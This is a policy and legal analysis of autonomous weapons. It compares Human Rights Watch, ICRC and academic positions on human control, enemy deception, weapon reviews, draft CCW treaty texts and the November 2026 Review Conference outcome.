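Human Rights Watch says control includes an operator who understands the system and can intervene. It also says the weapon must be predictable and reliable, and the user must limit what it targets, where it operates and for how long.

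This also gives the campaigners an answer to Schmitt, because they no longer need to claim that every AWS is unlawful. Their treaty would allow some. Its limits on area and time resemble those he relied on to argue that a crude weapon could be lawful, but a treaty would make them compulsory. His example of an empty desert also does little to counter the ban on targeting people, which Human Rights Watch would apply everywhere, including in policing.

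The ICRC also wants to ban AWS that target people, and it now uses the campaigners' phrase. Its November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". The two proposals differ mainly on weapons that attack objects. The ICRC's other proposed ban depends on whether users can understand and predict what a weapon will do, which the campaigners treat as only one part of control.

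The ICRC's rules and the campaigners' treaty might treat differently a loitering weapon that searches for one type of naval radar in a stretch of ocean with no civilian ships. Its software is simple and its user knows what will trigger it, but it has no radio link, so nobody can call it back for two days. The ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons would probably not cover it, although the ICRC would still require a way to neutralize it. The campaigners' treaty might ban it because no operator can intervene. This is uncertain because Human Rights Watch says only that rules "could be based" on the elements of control, and does not say whether high predictability can make up for the inability to intervene.

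### Little weight on deception

Deception has almost disappeared from the campaigners' case. Human Rights Watch does not mention hacking, spoofing or enemy trickery in its 2025 discussion of six human rights obligations and principles. The June 2026 briefing comes closest, remarking in passing that a system's data may be "contaminated", which need not mean that an enemy tampered with it. Stop Killer Robots' August 2026 briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, mentions neither deception nor unpredictability. It concentrates on starting negotiations, banning anti-personnel systems and securing meaningful human control. The ICRC also left deception out of its 2021 case for a ban.

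Schmitt had answered the brief warning in *Losing Humanity*. He wrote that fighters have pretended to be civilians for centuries, and nobody concludes that human-operated weapons are indiscriminate because their operators can be fooled. A rule against weapons that can be fooled this way would even reward the practice, because fighters could keep those weapons off the battlefield by hiding among civilians. This argument is convincing for fighters who disguise themselves to avoid attack, but it does not address an enemy who makes a civilian bus look like a troop carrier so that the weapon will destroy it.

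In the same article Schmitt called tampering "the one real risk", and imagined an enemy taking over an AWS by cyber attack and turning it on civilians. Schmitt, who opposed the ban, took hacking more seriously in 2013 than these recent campaign texts do. He pointed to the US policy of building in anti-tamper mechanisms. Those mechanisms would not stop an enemy who puts a misleading pattern on a bus, because that enemy does not tamper with the weapon.

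The campaigners may have little use for the point about deception. It supports the claim that users cannot foresee what an AWS will strike, but it fits less well with the claim that nobody would be responsible, since the enemy who deceived the weapon is an obvious person to blame.

### Would a perfect weapon be acceptable?

The campaigners combine objections to faulty machines with objections to any machine that kills people. Better technology would affect them very differently.

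| Objection | Would it still apply to a perfectly reliable weapon? |
|---|---|
| It misjudges who is a threat or a lawful target | No |
| Its errors fall more heavily on some groups | No |
| An enemy can deceive it | No, if it is reliable against tricks too |
| Nobody is responsible for its unlawful strikes | Hardly, since there would be none to answer for |
| Its developers need mass surveillance for training data | Yes, if reliability requires such data |
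| It cannot understand the value of the life it takes | Yes |

Human Rights Watch says explicitly that its dignity objection would apply even if AWS made no errors. In its view, respect for dignity depends on how someone decides to kill as well as on who dies. It argues that the decision must come from a being that understands what a life is worth, and that a machine matching people to data points lacks this understanding.

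It also argues that the technical faults may be permanent, calling it "implausible" that such systems could ever do what the right to life requires. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, call scholars who take this view "techno-pessimists". The position is risky for a campaign because it depends on a prediction about all future software, and software can already do many things that people once thought only humans could do. The dignity objection doesn't depend on such a prediction, but its ethical argument has to be sound.

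One difficulty is that ordinary weapons do not meet the standard either. An artillery crew firing at a distant position does not consider the worth of each person there. And the commander who launches an AWS is a human who can think about the deaths it may cause. The campaigners can reply that the commander decides too early, before anyone knows who will die. This makes an AWS worse than a sniper's rifle, but not obviously worse than a long bombardment.

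Schmitt objected that emotions also drive people to atrocities, as in Rwanda and the Balkans. Human Rights Watch grants that soldiers and police sometimes violate rights egregiously, but replies that people can also respect rights and face the consequences when they do not. Scholars still disagree about whether critics idealize the human alternative. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) answered three of these scholars and doubted that they would ever agree.

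The hardest case is an autonomous weapon that would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Banning it for the sake of dignity means accepting additional deaths to prevent a wrongful way of killing. That position is not absurd, since many people oppose torture even where it might save lives, but the campaigners would have to defend accepting those deaths.

The dignity objection also supports only half of the proposed prohibitions, because it is a reason to ban AWS that target people but not those that attack objects such as radars. For weapons that attack objects, the case for human control depends much more on error and unpredictability, so it would weaken as machines improve unless control is valuable for its own sake. Stop Killer Robots seems to think it is, since it complained in August 2026 that the talks' growing focus on legal compliance risked downplaying the "broader importance" of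 human control.

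## Deception as a legal test: the ICRC's 2025–2026 papers and the treaty talks

The ICRC left enemy deception out of its 2021 case for a ban but returned to it in an October 2025 legal paper on AWS and IHL, which it later reissued with an executive summary. The ICRC warns in the paper that an enemy may hack, spoof or use other countermeasures against an AWS in war, and that the weapon may interact in unforeseen ways with other weapons, including the enemy's. Because these dangers are greater in war than in peacetime, the ICRC considers AWS "inherently less reliable" in armed conflict.

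That compares a weapon in war with the same weapon in peace. As in 2019, the ICRC does not compare the reliability of autonomous weapons with that of human gunners or guided missiles, which enemies also try to mislead.

### What a commander must know before launch

IHL regulates "attacks", so the legal argument starts with when an attack begins. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack with an AWS begins when a person activates the weapon or when the weapon selects a target. The ICRC says it begins at activation, because only people can apply the law and no person intervenes after that. It cites the CCW's 1996 rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment an army lays the mine.

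When activating the weapon, the user must therefore make sure that every strike it might carry out will be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for the whole mission. The user must also allow for any reasonably foreseeable change in circumstances.

An enemy's trick can trigger a strike, so the ICRC requires the user to understand the weapon's sensors, its target profile, and how it may react to tampering, spoofing and other countermeasures. A user without that understanding cannot anticipate the weapon's effects, and launching it is "tantamount to blind firing". On this view, the launch is unlawful even if the weapon happens to hit only tanks.

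The ICRC draws an analogy with precision-guided bombs, which are not autonomous. False signals can send a GPS-guided bomb off course, and smoke can block the laser that a laser-guided bomb follows. A commander who does not know which guidance a bomb uses therefore cannot judge whether an attack with it would be lawful, or even useful.

The analogy shows that the duty is not unique to AWS, but it makes the duty look easier to meet than it is. A commander can learn in a sentence what defeats a laser-guided bomb, but nobody can list all the images that a neural network will misread. A misled AWS may also attack a different target, perhaps kilometres away, rather than just miss the one somebody chose, as a misled bomb does.

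### Indiscriminate attacks and indiscriminate weapons

The duty to foresee deception is part of the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which concerns a particular user in a particular place, while the ban on indiscriminate weapons concerns the design. An autonomous weapon that decoys can fool may therefore be legal in itself, with its use allowed in empty sea but not over a suburb.

Schmitt insisted on the same distinction in 2013, but a weapon could pass his test with a single lawful intended use. The ICRC requires that an army be able to use it lawfully in *all* the normal or expected circumstances. If a manufacturer designed an AWS for both the open sea and cities, and it worked well only at sea, Schmitt would restrict where armies use it, while the ICRC's test would make the weapon itself illegal. Since deception is a normal part of war, the ICRC's test might also rule out any AWS that is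 very easy to fool, though the ICRC does not draw that conclusion.

The ICRC thinks two kinds of autonomous weapon would probably be illegal by design: those that keep learning after launch, which have worried it since 2019, and complex swarms based on machine learning. Drones reacting to one another can behave in ways nobody programmed, so engineers can predict a swarm's behavior only as probabilities. The ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects.

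Probabilities alone are a weak reason for that conclusion. Gunners also know only how widely shells tend to scatter, not exactly where each one will land, and that does not make every gun an indiscriminate weapon. But an enemy has much more influence over what a swarm's sensors detect than over how shells scatter, and if it feeds the sensors something the engineers did not expect, the calculated probabilities no longer apply. One deceived drone might also spread its error to the others. The ICRC does not connect swarms with deception in this way, though doing so would strengthen its case.

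### An illustration: the decoy between the apartment blocks

In a hypothetical case, an army launches a loitering weapon that spends two hours searching 400 square kilometres for the signal of one type of air-defence radar. The area includes a small town, where the enemy has put a cheap transmitter on a garage roof between two apartment blocks to copy the signal. The weapon detects the copied signal, dives and kills several residents. Nothing has malfunctioned, since the signal matched the target profile.

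What the attacker should have foreseen depends mostly on what it could have known. If the enemy has used such decoys for months, a strike on one is foreseeable. The commander then has to find out whether the weapon can distinguish a decoy from a real radar, perhaps by checking the signal against a camera image. If it cannot, launching it over the town is very hard to defend. The commander could exclude the town from the search area, so that a strike on a decoy would probably waste only a munition. The ICRC adds that the rule of precautions may require a non-autonomous weapon where one is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. Here, a drone operator with a working video link might have noticed the apartment blocks.

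Proportionality is harder to judge. The ICRC accepts that when loitering weapons hunt radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, the commander may weigh each strike's military advantage in light of the whole attack. Destroying a real radar could help clear the way for aircraft, but destroying a decoy achieves almost nothing, so almost any civilian death would be excessive. If the commander had to guarantee the lawfulness of what the ICRC calls "any and all possible strikes", no army could lawfully launch such a weapon near a town, because a decoy is always possible. The ICRC's references to what is "reasonably foreseeable" allow a more workable reading, under which a commander whose enemy had never used decoys might have acted lawfully even though people died.

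The ICRC's paper deals with the attacker, but IHL also places duties on the deceiver. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, lists decoys among the permitted ruses, so copying a radar signal in an empty field is lawful. Putting the copy between apartment blocks may breach the protocol, which requires each side, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas and to protect the civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations. Whether a decoy is itself a military objective is debatable, but the duty to protect civilians applies either way. Choosing the site in order to get civilians killed would be far worse. Even when one side unlawfully hides behind civilians, the attacker keeps its own duties towards them under the protocol, so both sides may have broken the law in the same strike.

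### Are existing law and testing enough?

The ICRC's reasoning can also be used to argue against its call for a treaty. If IHL already forbids launching an AWS without knowing how it reacts to decoys, states might only need to obey existing law. Additional Protocol I also requires its parties to review the legality of every new weapon, and the United States, which never joined the protocol, reviews its weapons under its own policy. The US government largely favours letting each state set its own controls in line with IHL, according to Guardian reporting summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

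Pentagon Directive 3000.09 is the best-known example of such controls. The Defense Department issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The 2023 version required realistic tests to show that an AWS works as intended against adaptive adversaries who use countermeasures. It also required anti-tamper mechanisms, and many AWS needed approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Such a test programme has an advantage over a treaty because engineers can add a new trick to the tests within weeks, while changing a treaty's wording may take years.

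But the directive is internal policy, which the department can change. The 2023 version let the deputy defense secretary waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review. The Guardian reported in November 2026 that the Pentagon had set up its own working group on autonomous weapons, which suggests that US policy is still developing. Other armies don't have to test against countermeasures to the same standard, or publish anything about how they test.

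The ICRC accepts much of this reply. It says its recommendations are grounded in existing IHL, and that a rigorous review should already lead a state to impose many of the limits the ICRC wants. It calls reviews essential but insufficient, mainly because states disagree about what existing law requires of an AWS. Two honest reviewers in different countries could examine the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions. Under a treaty, they would apply the same rules, and manufacturers would know those rules before designing a weapon.

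A state also has to repeat its review whenever a software change affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets, and there is no time to do so if the weapon learns during a mission. Reviewers judge a weapon in its normal or expected use and cannot know whether an enemy will later put a decoy in a particular place.

The history of mines supports the ICRC here. The general rules of IHL always covered mines, but states still thought mines needed special restrictions in 1980 and stricter ones in 1996. Most states then banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. In 1907, states had already agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. General law had not been enough to make militaries build in that safeguard. The precedent is weaker evidence of how many states will join a new treaty, and the ICRC admits that military powers are reluctant to give up mines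 before their potential adversaries do.

The limits on where and for how long an AWS may operate are the part of the ICRC's proposal most useful against deception, because keeping the weapon away from civilians protects them even from many tricks that no tester has thought of. But these limits would also prevent armies from using AWS in many of the places where they fight.

### What the draft treaty text would require

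By 2026 the GGE had spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems ("LAWS"), the treaty talks' term for AWS. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was provisional and did not settle whether the agreement would be binding. The chair circulated a new draft in July 2026, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) assessed it in August.

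| Issue | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft, as the ICRC describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires | Ban on use | Ban on use |
| Predictability and explainability | Neither term appears, but users should be able to anticipate effects "adequately" | Requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
| Testing | Includes realistic simulations of operational use | Includes realistic and variable operational environments |
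| Types of target | Military objects only | No such restriction |
| AWS that target people | No ban | No ban |

The ban in the top row is narrower than the one the ICRC wants, because it depends only on a weapon's effects and not on whether anyone can explain how the weapon works. The July explainability requirement would have closed part of that gap. The ICRC urged states to keep it, but Russia and India resisted it, along with other terms, at the GGE session a few weeks later.

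The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to achieve this through a responsible chain of command, limits on area, duration and number of strikes, and a way to deactivate the weapon or make it disable itself. An AWS was not to change its mission parameters significantly, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. This rule would address the ICRC's worry about weapons that learn during use, at least where the changes are large.

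The December draft does not mention deception. It refers to countermeasures only in an exception that lets states keep a few otherwise unlawful AWS for training and for developing defences against such weapons. A lawyer could still derive a duty to foresee spoofing from the ban on effects that users cannot anticipate "in the circumstances of their use", since those circumstances include an enemy. The ICRC has not pressed for anything more explicit. Its legal paper includes tampering and spoofing among the things a user must understand, but the treaty rules it proposes mention only "error or malfunction".

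In August 2026 the ICRC asked for two additions:

1. a ban on developing or using AWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that otherwise represents people;
2. a restriction of all other AWS to military objectives by nature.

The ban's wording follows the 1997 definition of an anti-personnel mine. Whether the ban applies depends on what sets the weapon off, so a manufacturer could not avoid it by saying that the weapon was meant only for soldiers. The ICRC argued that such weapons could also end up with police forces, armed groups and criminals.

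Neither addition would have saved the residents in the decoy example. The weapon targeted military radars, which are military objectives by nature, and the enemy copied a radar's signal. Restricting the types of target does little against an enemy who imitates a permitted target.

The ICRC wanted the additions partly so that the text would not "merely restate" IHL. Without them, a state that thinks existing law is enough could say the draft proves its point. The ICRC nevertheless called the July draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations, and proposed starting them in 2027. In September the GGE adopted a report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls it heavily watered down. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

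### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties opened their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on 16 November and finished just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. A slower plan, for a binding protocol by 2028, had the support of a clear majority early in the week, according to Løvold. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

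Løvold describes how the wording weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and a heavily qualified sentence suggested that any agreement would mainly clarify or codify existing law. The "protocol" later became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, states were only to "elaborate" an instrument, and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, the two parts of the ICRC's proposal.

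The Swiss foreign ministry and the ICRC described the same basic outcome but judged it very differently. The ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument as a significant step forward, in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. States gave themselves until 2028, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explained that the rules they propose could be binding or optional.

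Russia resisted most. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations, which does not explain Moscow's reasons for opposing them. The United States was also reluctant to accept a binding treaty, although diplomats told the Guardian that its delegates, unlike Russia's, were looking for a compromise. Some military powers argued that IHL is already sufficient. The Associated Press suggested that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop these weapons. Both explanations may be true, since a state that trusts its own reviews has little reason to accept outside limits on what it builds.

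The position of some US allies is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarizing the Guardian, listed South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet France and Germany, unlike Britain, had joined an Irish-led call for a strict negotiating mandate in October. According to the same summary, European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, had said they supported or would accept a new protocol. France and Germany may have been willing to negotiate while hoping for softer rules.

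The mandate requires consensus again for any text that states draft by 2028, so Russia, the United States or any other party can still prevent it from becoming binding.
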